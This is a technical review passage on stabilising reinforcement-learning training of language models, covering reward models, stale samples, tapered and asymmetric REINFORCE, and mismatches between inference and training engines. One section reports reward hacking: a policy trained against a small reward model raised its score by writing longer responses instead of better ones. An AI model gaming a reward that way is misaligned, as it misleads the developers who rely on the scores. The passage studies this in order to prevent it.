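RLOO has no critic for PAR to help, but PAR would keep its full effect on the size of the update. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, as Niu and colleagues note for their own bounded reward, so RLOO's advantages with four independent responses would have a variance of at most 0.33. These bounds exclude the KL penalty, which remains unbounded. The gradient would also stay unbiased, but for a new objective, the average probability of beating the reference response.

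### A small reward model that needed help and a large one that did not

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA used GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Without a KL penalty, this is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline and each advantage divided by the group's standard deviation. RLOO omits that division and otherwise differs only by the constant factor K/(K−1), where K is the group size, and in how the loss averages over tokens.

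Training collapsed in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size. The table shows the best checkpoint before collapse for three setups, all with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Style control adjusts the Arena-Hard chat score for features such as length and formatting.

| Setup | Step | Arena-Hard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
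| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Sequence-level loss and bounded reward | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The token-level loss divides by the total length of the batch, as in DAPO, while the sequence-level loss divides by each response's length, as in standard GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that the sequence-level loss limited the growth in response length. The bounded reward subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

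Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as an effective remedy for early collapse, but all three setups included it, so these results do not show its effect. They also did not report the bounded reward with a token-level loss, so it may have worked only in combination with the change of loss. They reported one figure per setup, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Between steps 550 and 950, the plain Arena-Hard score rose while the style-controlled score fell slightly, which suggests that some of the extra training improved style more than content.

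It is also unclear how much the tanh limits outliers here. Suppose one of eight responses has an extreme score and the other seven are nearly equal. GRPO alone gives advantages of about 2.65 and −0.38, and tanh turns these into 0.99 and −0.36. If the shaped rewards then go through GRPO's usual normalisation, they return to about 2.65 and −0.38, but the differences among the seven ordinary responses roughly double. The benefit may therefore have come from a clearer ranking of ordinary responses rather than from a smaller advantage for the outlier.

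With a 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy, training was stable without any of these measures. The run with a token-level loss, raw scores and no KL penalty reached 91.0 on Arena-Hard and 75.0 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The run with all three measures reached 90.0 and 73.8 percent. The two runs differ in three ways, so one measure could have helped while another hurt.

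The contrast with the 7-billion-parameter reward model suggests that reward errors are a cause of collapse, but these experiments also used different policies. A better-controlled comparison trained one policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy increased its reward by writing longer responses, and its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially under style control. With the largest, response length was much more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 percent higher. These results are stronger evidence about reward hacking than about collapse.

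Wang and colleagues also found that when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, its misleading scores often made training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. They therefore took prompts from the reward model's own dataset. Standard tests can miss this kind of weakness. On RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the smallest model scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2.

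The main recipe with the large reward model deliberately created outliers by giving any response to an English prompt that contained text in another language a reward 10 below the lowest score in the batch. In a group of eight whose scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1, this penalty cuts the differences in advantage among the other seven to less than a third. Training remained stable, perhaps because the penalty correctly discouraged mixing languages or because mixed-language responses were rare. Under RLOO, the penalised response would have an advantage of −10 or lower, so training might not remain stable.

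Reward models can improve without getting larger. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalised reward models during training whenever small edits or irrelevant inserted sentences raised a response's score. Policies trained with these reward models showed less reward hacking.

The KL penalty also remains useful when the reward model is strong. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with a 235-billion-parameter reward model that reasons about pairs of responses before scoring them. The developers set the KL coefficient to 0.03 to preserve the policy's other abilities. This stage took only about 30 steps, too few to test long-run stability.

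### What a ceiling hides

With a hard ceiling of 5, responses that score 6 and 9 earn the same reward. If every response in a group exceeds the ceiling, RLOO's advantages contain only differences in the KL penalty, which pull the policy back toward the reference. A sigmoid keeps the order of the responses but shrinks the differences between their rewards until the penalty outweighs them. In both cases the policy stops learning from its best responses, whether or not the reward model ranks them correctly.

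Niu and colleagues avoid this by replacing scores with ranks. Each response's reward is the fraction of the other responses in its group that it beats, so the rewards in a group of four are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. No outlier can dominate, and the best response always gets a clearly higher reward than the second best. But each response is compared with others from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy's scores rise, and training keeps rewarding whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Ranks also give a trivial difference in score the same weight as a large one. In GRPO runs on writing tasks, ranking improved results in most domains, but Niu and colleagues did not test whether ranking prevents collapse in long runs.

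How much a ceiling on the reward harms training depends on how well the reward model ranks the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts its theoretical analysis from the optimal policy π⋆, which gives exponentially more weight to responses with higher rewards. The win rate collapses as the policy moves away from the reference if the reward model reverses the order of its top responses, but it soon approaches the best possible if the model ranks only the top 10 percent correctly. A ceiling therefore protects against the first kind of reward model but discards useful information from the second.

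A bounded reward can still separate strong responses if they don't all score near the maximum. Zhang and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of written criteria they met. For medical questions, they refined the criteria by comparing pairs of already excellent responses. The trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7 percent with the original criteria and 34.4 percent with the refined ones.

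## Stale samples: why plain REINFORCE collapses, and two repairs

REINFORCE can collapse if it trains for too long on old responses, even with bounded rewards of 0 and 1. Developers reuse responses because new ones are slow to collect. When a task involves running code or browsing the web, a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive, and a system that waits for it before every update leaves its processors idle.

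Two papers trace the collapse to negative examples, the responses that score below the baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of negative examples that the policy has become unlikely to produce. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) lowers the baseline instead.

### An objective with no maximum

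Let μ be the sampling policy, which stays fixed while the policy π changes. On samples from μ, plain REINFORCE with baseline c and no importance ratio follows on average the gradient of

J(π) = E_μ[ (r(y) − c) · log π(y) ]

J is not the expected reward. A log-probability is at most 0 but has no minimum. If μ can produce a response that scores below c, the coefficient r − c on its log-probability is negative, and J grows without limit as the policy's probability of that response approaches zero. This does no harm in on-policy training, because the policy almost never samples a response that has almost no probability, but a fixed set of samples still contains that response as often as it did at the start.

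Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and each makes up half of the samples. A single logit z, the log-odds of A, controls the policy. The table shows the average gradient with respect to z as B becomes rarer under the policy.

| Policy's probability of B | Fresh samples | Old samples, c = 0.5 | Old samples, c = 0.25 | Old samples, c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
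| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.24 |

In the first row the policy equals the sampling policy, so the baseline makes no difference. With fresh samples, the gradient then fades as B becomes rare. With old samples and c = 0.5 (the mean reward), the gradient stays at 0.25 even as B becomes rare. At c = 0.25 it shrinks but never falls below 0.125. RLOO's baseline equals the mean reward on average, so it has the same problem as c = 0.5 when it reuses samples without a correction.

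At c = −0.5 both coefficients are positive, and the objective becomes 0.75 · log π(A) + 0.25 · log π(B). Its maximum is at π(A) = 0.75 and π(B) = 0.25. Training is now stable, but the policy still gives the worse response, B, a quarter of the time.

A language model uses the same weights for all its text, so a push on z that never fades can damage unrelated responses. The push would be harmless if every response had its own logit, because the policy would settle on A. Le Roux and colleagues describe this push as a destructive force on the model's parameters that eventually produces degenerate behaviour.

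This may explain why the *GVPO++* run diverged when Zhang and colleagues removed the log-ratio term and trained on r_k − r̄ alone. However, the samples in that run were at most three updates old, so the effect had little time to build up on any one batch.

### How the baseline pulls the policy toward old samples or away from them

When rewards can be positive or negative, Le Roux and colleagues show that the loss, −J, splits into four parts:

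loss = C + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π) − c · KL(μ ‖ π)

C does not depend on the policy being trained. μ⁺ is the sampling policy μ restricted to responses with positive rewards and reweighted by reward, and R⁺ is the sum of those rewards, each weighted by the probability that μ produces the response. μ⁻ and R⁻ are defined the same way for negative rewards, using their absolute values.

Training lowers the first divergence, which moves the policy toward the good responses. The second has a minus sign, so training increases it and moves the policy away from the bad ones. In the last term, a positive baseline c pushes the policy away from all of μ's samples, good or bad, while a negative c pulls it back toward μ.

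The policy is the second argument of each divergence, so the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an output that the first distribution can produce. A term that rewards a larger divergence therefore has no upper limit.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a baseline can guarantee stability only if it is no higher than the lowest reward. With such a baseline, no response has a negative coefficient, so the policy cannot learn from its mistakes by making them less likely. Stopping early and adding a KL penalty toward μ also limit how much the policy can learn from negative examples.

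### First repair: taper the negative examples

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats good and bad responses differently. With any baseline already subtracted from the reward R, and with ρ = π(y)/μ(y) as the importance ratio of the whole response, the update follows the average over the samples of

R · ∇log π(y) if R ≥ 0

min(ρ, 1) · R · ∇log π(y) if R < 0

In TOPR, the weight of a negative example falls toward zero as the policy stops producing it. Suppose A and B now have rewards of 1 and −1, and each again makes up half of the samples. Plain REINFORCE with no baseline pushes z by 0.5 at every step. TOPR also starts at 0.5, but its push falls to 0.015 by the time B's probability reaches 0.01.

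Several older methods differ from TOPR only in these two weights.

| Method | Weight of positive examples | Weight of negative examples | Objective has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | No |
| Importance sampling | ρ | ρ | Yes |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(ρ, 1) | min(ρ, 1) | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | min(ρ, 1) | Yes |

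Importance sampling corrects exactly for old samples, but its weights can be very large because ρ is a product over tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 2 percent more likely, ρ reaches about 20,000. Capping the weight at 1 prevents a single bad response from dominating the update. For positive examples, TOPR keeps the weight at 1 even when ρ is tiny, so a correct answer that the policy now rarely gives still counts fully in the update, whereas importance sampling would give it almost no weight.

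Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper limit. For ρ below 1, a negative example contributes R · ρ, which rises only to zero as the response's probability π(y) falls to zero, whereas its contribution under plain REINFORCE, R · log π(y), rises to infinity. The proof requires that the weight can fall to zero. With any fixed minimum above zero, the objective again has no upper limit if some rewards are negative.

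TOPR's ideal policy does not always maximize expected reward. If all correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the ideal policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as μ. But if two responses that are equally common under μ earn 1 and 0.5, the ideal policy still gives the weaker one a third of the time, because TOPR trains the model to imitate positive examples in proportion to their reward.

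Response length may also matter. If each token of a 500-token response becomes 2 percent less likely, ρ falls to about 0.00004. In a 10,000-token response, a drop of only 0.1 percent per token has about the same effect. On long reasoning tasks, TOPR might therefore soon stop using its negative examples and become ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Le Roux and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so they did not test this.

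### Tests of TOPR on school mathematics

The main tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 training problems, about 120,000 in all, and trained on them in a single pass without generating new ones. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline and no KL penalty.

Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its answers were invalid because they lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program looked for. PPO soon stopped improving because the importance ratios of most responses moved outside its clipping range, where the gradient is zero. DPO did better, but TOPR reached the highest accuracy and was the only one of the four methods to substantially reduce invalid answers. Training on correct answers alone was stable but less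 accurate than TOPR. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues then tested whether the cap on the ratio matters. In the standard setup, ordinary importance sampling performed as well as TOPR, but its average gradient norm kept growing as the samples became staler. The setup limited the damage because the software scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1 and only about a third of the examples were negative.

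A repeat of the test used a gradient limit of 100 and 60 percent negative examples. TOPR did worse than before but still improved on the starting model. Importance sampling made the model worse, raising bad outputs from 12 to 31 percent. The test shows that a strict gradient limit can hide an unstable update rule, but because both settings changed together, it does not show how much each contributed.

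### How many negative examples help

With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline c gives each correct answer a weight of 1 − c and each wrong one a weight of 1 + c. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, their effective share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / ( p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) )

If c is the mean reward, 2p − 1, this share is always 50 percent. On easy prompts, a few wrong answers with large weights balance many correct answers with small ones. On hard prompts, a few correct answers have the large weights and many wrong answers have the small ones.

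Le Roux and colleagues varied the effective share on two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 answers each, one with 10 percent correct answers and the other with 50 percent. On both datasets, TOPR was most accurate at an effective share of about 10 to 20 percent, and its accuracy dropped markedly above 50 percent. The optimum was about the same in a test on MATH. For the half-correct dataset, this share requires a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0. Plain REINFORCE would be especially unstable at such a baseline, but TOPR's taper makes it usable. The higher baseline may help by directing more of the training toward hard problems, which produce most of the wrong answers.

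Truncated importance sampling, which also caps the weights of correct answers, did much worse than TOPR when the effective share was low. The many negative examples lowered the probability of correct answers as well, and the small ratios then kept that probability from recovering. But at its best setting, truncated importance sampling was slightly more accurate than TOPR, so TOPR's advantage is its robustness.

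Developers can also change the mix of answers directly. Le Roux and colleagues generated 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with random wrong answers, a method they call Anna Karenina sampling. Over several rounds of training with fresh datasets, the method reached 79.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

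### Second repair: lower the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) uses no importance ratio, so it does not need the sampling policy's probabilities. For language models, its update coefficient is

r − (r̄ + δ)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and a negative δ lowers the baseline. Papers disagree about the sign. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, subtract δ, so that a positive value lowers the baseline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds δ but gives 0.01 as the recommended value, which would raise the baseline. Arnal and colleagues recommend about −0.1 with rewards of 1 and −1. All values of δ below follow their convention.

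*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the loss with a lower baseline into ordinary REINFORCE and a second term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's responses. At δ = −0.1, the imitation term has a weight of 0.1. It pulls the policy toward μ, just as a negative c does in the four-part loss.

Arnal and colleagues work out where training ends if each response has its own logit and the gradients are exact. Let m be the mean reward under μ. For any baseline c below m, the policy converges to

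π(y) = max( μ(y) · (r(y) − c) − τ, 0 ) / (m − c)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. How often μ produces a response therefore matters as well as its reward. Suppose μ gives a mediocre response (reward 0.6) 60 percent of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 10 percent of the time and a bad one (reward 0) 30 percent of the time, so that m = 0.46.

| Baseline c | Mediocre | Excellent | Bad | Expected reward |
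|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.46 |
| −1 | 65.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0% | 0.66 |
| 0.46 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

At c = 0.46 the policy keeps only the mediocre response, because μ produces it so often. If the policy then generates the next set of samples, the excellent response never appears and training cannot recover it. At c = 0, a second round raises the excellent response's share to 31.6 percent, and it eventually dominates. A very low baseline also avoids the collapse but slows training, as the row for c = −1 shows.

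Arnal and colleagues prove that a round with a baseline below the mean never lowers the expected reward. They also prove that repeated rounds reach the best possible reward only if the baseline is below a threshold that depends on μ. They describe an abrupt loss of diversity when the baseline reaches the mean, but their formula also allows diversity to be lost at lower baselines. In the example, the excellent response disappears at any baseline of 0.4 or higher.

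A simulation with 100 options and a mean reward of 0.54 agrees with the theory. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, policies trained with baselines at or above the mean got stuck on an inferior option. Policies trained with baselines just below the mean, at 0.525 and 0.54, also ended with lower rewards than those trained with baselines of 0.5 or less.

### Seven collapses in seven runs

Arnal and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems, with eight answers per prompt. They updated the sampling policy only every 250 steps. When δ was negative, training accuracy tended to rise faster the closer δ was to zero. When δ was zero or positive, both training and test accuracy collapsed, and larger values led to earlier collapse. In a further test on the Llama model, all seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, and all seven with δ = −0.1 remained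 stable. Results on a larger dataset and a smaller Llama model supported the same conclusion.

Because the runs were repeated, this is some of the clearest evidence that a small change to the update coefficient can prevent collapse. The cause of the collapse is less certain. Arnal and colleagues attribute it to a loss of diversity, and the models' entropy did fall, but their theorem does not predict the drop in training accuracy at δ = 0. With rewards of 1 and −1, a policy with a separate logit for every response would end up answering correctly whenever the samples included both correct and wrong answers. The drop must come from something the theorem leaves out, most plausibly the weights that all prompts share.

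Plain REINFORCE also collapsed on GSM8K, even though its baseline of zero was well below the mean reward. About a third of the examples in Le Roux and colleagues' standard dataset were negative, so the mean was about 0.33. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, and the baseline was too high for problems where most answers were wrong, so those problems could have caused the collapse. The shared weights could also have caused it, because the objective has no upper limit as long as any example has a negative coefficient.

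It is also surprising that such a small shift is enough. In the example with two responses and rewards of 1 and −1, the push on z stays at 0.5 as the bad response disappears if δ = 0, and falls only to 0.45 if δ = −0.1.

Groups whose responses all get the same reward may explain more of the effect. They contribute nothing at δ = 0, but at δ = −0.1 each of their responses gets a coefficient of 0.1. Training then slightly reinforces the older policy's answers to these prompts, even when every answer is wrong. This could hold the shared weights in place. Arnal and colleagues did not test training without these groups, so this explanation is a guess.

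They also compared AsymRE at δ = −0.1 with GRPO, again updating the sampling policy every 250 steps. AsymRE learned faster and reached higher test accuracy on both models, although they say firm conclusions need more tests.

### What a KL penalty adds

Neither repair uses a KL penalty toward the reference policy. Cao and colleagues call an update on old samples consistent if it leaves the best policy unchanged. They consider updates that may include a weight on each response, a KL penalty and a baseline for each prompt, and prove that only two kinds can be consistent.

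One repair uses the importance ratio of the full response, which is too noisy for long text. The other repair includes the KL penalty in the reward and uses a correct baseline, such as the group mean of the penalised rewards.

At the optimum π⋆, all penalised rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero regardless of which policy generated the responses. Old samples therefore do not move the policy away from π⋆.

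In the first example, with rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and equally common old samples, the penalty changes the constant push of 0.25 on z to

0.25 · (1 − βz)

The push stops at the optimum, z = 1/β. When β = 0.1, that is z = 10. When β = 0.001, it is z = 1,000, so the penalty offers almost no protection in practice even though a stable optimum exists.

The software must also recompute the penalty as the policy changes. Hugging Face's RLOO trainer keeps the penalty fixed for each batch, so the push does not shrink over several steps on the same responses. It relies on clipping to limit those steps instead.

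Cao and colleagues show that the consistent update is equivalent to minimising the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt. This variance is the squared-distance loss from the NVIDIA comparison, applied to old samples. The equivalence may help explain why methods such as OAPL, which use similar squared losses, could train on samples hundreds of updates old.

The argument holds only when the text so far determines each next state. This is true when a model writes an answer on its own, but not when an agent receives unpredictable results from a website or another program. In that case, π⋆ is generally no longer a stationary point of the update.

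### The lower baseline as pessimism

When data cover only some of the possible responses, a learner can overestimate the value of the rest. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on fixed datasets, usually address this with pessimism, where the learner assumes the worst case consistent with the data.

Cao and colleagues prove that lowering the baseline has this effect when a KL penalty is also present. Under certain conditions, training is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks a reward function that fits the data but makes the policy score as badly as possible relative to the sampling policy, and the policy maximises its reward under that function. Training therefore treats the rewards of responses that the data barely cover pessimistically.

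If the baseline is the unshifted group mean, the guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might consider. Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement, so that the learned policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. In both cases, the amount by which the learned policy can fall short shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

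The proof uses a shift of

δ = −(k − 1) / (2k√n)

for k responses per prompt. With eight responses and 10,000 prompts, δ is about −0.004, far smaller than the −0.1 that Arnal and colleagues recommend. The constants in such proofs are rarely a practical guide, but the formula implies that the shift should shrink as the dataset grows. A lower baseline also moves the stationary point slightly away from π⋆, and a smaller shift reduces this error.

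The theory does not directly explain the seven stable runs, because Arnal and colleagues trained without the KL penalty that the proof requires. The guarantees also apply to the policy that minimises the loss, which a neural network may not reach. Adding a KL penalty to AsymRE and varying δ with dataset size would test the theory more directly.

### Damping negative examples by remoteness

TOPR reduces a negative example's weight based on a comparison between the current policy and the sampling policy. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, instead use the response's remoteness, −log π(y), which depends only on the current policy. They prove that repeated training on the same negative example makes it more remote without weakening the next push. With a positive example, by contrast, each step makes the response more likely and the next push weaker.

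Whether the policy settles depends on the ratio of total negative weight to total positive weight. If the ratio is below 1, the policy can settle at a stable point beyond the one that positive examples alone would give. At exactly 1 the policy usually drifts forever, and above 1 no stable point exists. A group-mean baseline makes the ratio exactly 1 on any prompt with mixed rewards, and lowering the baseline takes it below 1. Even then, the policy does not always settle. In the first two-response example, c = 0.25 gives a ratio of one third, but the push on z never stops because the stable point would require a negative probability for B.

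Their method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies the coefficient of each negative example by

min( 1, (π(y)/π₀)^s )

where π₀ is a threshold probability and s sets how quickly the weight falls. Negative examples that the policy still produces fairly often keep their full weight. TOPR is the special case in which s = 1 and the threshold is the response's probability under μ. Without the taper, the probability of a repeatedly penalised response eventually falls exponentially with time. With it, the fall slows to a power of time, t^(−1/s). For language tasks, DRPO uses the average remoteness per token, so its weights should depend less on response length than TOPR's.

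Huo and colleagues tested the cause of the instability in a simulation by changing near and remote negative examples separately. Most collapses still occurred when they removed the near examples, but none occurred when they removed or capped the remote ones. Reducing the weight of all negative examples also prevented collapse. However, the simulated policy drew a continuous number from a bell curve, where the push from a negative example grows with distance. In a language model's output layer, that push is bounded, so remote examples may do less damage.

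A second simulation supports keeping some negative examples. As their total weight increased, the reward rose above the level that positive examples alone could reach, then fell, and training collapsed at the highest weights.

The language test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Countdown puzzles. All methods trained on a fixed set of correct solutions and wrong answers. The table shows averages over five late checkpoints.

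| Measure | AsymRE | TOPR variant | DPO | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the most likely answer | 6.8% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Solved at least once in 8 attempts | 14.4% | 14.4% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Valid expressions | 99.5% | 99.1% | 66.2% | 99.4% |

AsymRE, TOPR and DRPO all avoided the large number of invalid answers that plain REINFORCE produced on GSM8K. The differences among them are small, and the TOPR version estimated its reference policy during training instead of using the true sampling policy. DPO started from a different checkpoint, so its poor result is harder to interpret. In a separate set of runs with two random seeds, models trained only on positive examples solved 14.0 percent of puzzles within eight attempts. Adding negative examples raised that rate by less than two percentage points, even with the best taper.

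### Longer responses and other rivals

AsymRE did less well in an independent test on long reasoning problems. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens and samples 64 to 79 updates old. Across seven benchmarks, AsymRE averaged 47.2 percent and GRPO 47.0 percent. GRPO averaged 57.8 percent when trained on nearly fresh samples, so lowering the baseline recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to staleness.

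Lei and colleagues' own method, MinPRO, averaged 58.3 percent with the same stale samples. It weights each token by the product of its importance ratio and the smallest ratio among earlier tokens, so a token counts for less if the policy would probably not have written the text before it. Even with samples 256 to 271 updates old, MinPRO averaged 57.2 percent.

This result is consistent with the seven stable runs. Lei and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest benchmark average, which hides any later collapse, and they had to adapt AsymRE to their own setup. Still, the result suggests that stability alone does not make old samples as useful as fresh ones. MinPRO uses the sampling policy's probabilities to identify text that the current policy would no longer write, and AsymRE does not use them.

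Some asynchronous systems have no usable record of those probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) proposes a method for them and attributes the instability to the size of the loss. A group's advantages sum to zero, but the loss multiplies each one by the response's average negative log-probability per token. If the policy finds the wrong answers much less likely than the correct ones, the positive and negative terms no longer cancel. This imbalance is a useful warning sign but may not cause the instability, because updates depend on the gradient of the loss rather than its value. In the first example, the push on z at c = 0.5 stays at 0.25 however large the loss becomes.

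## When the software that samples and the software that trains disagree

The inference engine that generates responses (such as vLLM or SGLang) and the training engine that computes gradients (such as FSDP or Megatron) give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with the same weights. Samples from the newest weights can therefore be off-policy, with an importance ratio close to 1 rather than exactly 1. Engineers call this difference the training–inference mismatch, and it can make REINFORCE collapse even when no samples are stale.

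### Where the gap comes from

Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect their sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The sampling and training engines add the same numbers in different orders, and even a single engine can change the order when the batch size changes. Inference engines also often use lower precision to save time.

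The mismatch barely affects most tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence generated by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the engines nearly agree on most of its tokens. But after "The problem states", the inference engine generated "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a new line. In training runs on a smaller model, the largest log-probability gaps came close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

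The gaps are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A rounding error can change which experts are chosen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a token whose probability is 0.9 in the inference engine and 0.001 in the training engine because of such a change. They put the importance ratio at about 900, but these probabilities give 1/900, and a ratio of 900 would require them to be swapped. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gaps and found that rounding explains the many small ones, while differences in expert choice greatly amplify the few extreme ones.

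Small differences between the probabilities that the two programs assign to each token compound over a response. Over 1,000 tokens, a probability ratio of 1.001 per token multiplies to 2.7, and a ratio of 1.01 multiplies to about 21,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If each token's log-ratio varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of 0.32. For 32,768 tokens it is 1.8, so response ratios of 6 or 1/6 would be common.

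### Training with the gap removed

The most direct test of whether the mismatch causes collapse is to remove it. The *Diagnosing* project built an inference engine, VeXact, that shares its model code with the training engine and fixes the order of every sum, so the probabilities match to the last bit. The project trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen model with REINFORCE, using each batch for one update. With vLLM, the run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on the AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same setup reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact. Since only the inference engine differed, these runs are strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

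GRPO's clip did not prevent the problem. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it dropped to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. Runs with two other random seeds supported this conclusion.

In that vLLM run, the training engine computed both probabilities in the importance ratio, so the ratio measured staleness but not the mismatch. The project's KL estimates, computed from this ratio, stayed close to those of the stable run while the reward was already falling. To see the mismatch, engineers therefore have to log the inference engine's own probabilities. But using those probabilities in the ratio was not enough to fix training, and the reward still fell to about 0.4.

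### How a small gap builds up

Marek and Ryabinin offer an explanation for the growth of the damage. Suppose the next token is either A or B, the policy gives A a probability of 0.50, and the inference engine gives it 0.51. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. But without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes the log-odds of A by an average of

0.51 · 0.5 − 0.49 · 0.5 = 0.01

If the inference engine stayed fixed, this push would end once the policy reached 0.51. In practice, the system copies the new weights to the engine after each update. If the engine still gives A a slightly higher probability than the policy does after every copy, the push never ends. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift.

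A group-mean baseline reduces drift but does not remove it. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising start to a response and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at exactly the points where the model has something to learn.

One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles, using slightly altered weights for sampling. When the sampling weights were updated along with the policy, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, and most stable with group-mean baselines. When the sampling policy stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The lower baseline that protects REINFORCE on old samples could therefore make a mismatch more harmful, because it strengthens the pull toward the sampling policy.

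Multiplying each token's gradient by its importance ratio cancels the drift. In the example, the ratios are 0.50/0.51 for A and 0.50/0.49 for B, which makes the average push zero. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, instead subtracts the average gradient under the inference engine's probabilities. It did better than importance weighting when the inference engine used very low precision. Not every mismatch needs a correction, though. With a milder loss of precision, plain REINFORCE stayed stable for 800 steps and performed about as well as the corrected versions.

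### When token-level weights are accurate enough

Weighting each token by its own ratio is only an approximation, since the reward belongs to the whole response. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out when it holds. If the inference engine's policy μ generates the responses, the expected reward of the policy π is

J = E_μ[ ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) · R(x, y) ]

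Write the ratio of token t as ρ_t = 1 + δ_t. The ratio of the whole response is then

Π_t (1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + Σ_{s<t} δ_s · δ_t + …

If every δ is tiny, the products of two or more δ's are negligible, which leaves 1 + Σ δ_t. The gradient of δ_t is the gradient of ρ_t, which equals ρ_t · ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t). This gives

∇J ≈ E_μ[ R(x, y) · Σ_t ρ_t · ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

which is REINFORCE with a weight on each token. The table compares the exact ratio of a 1,000-token response with the approximation.

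| Ratio of each token | Exact ratio of the response | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 1.01 | About 21,000 | 11 |

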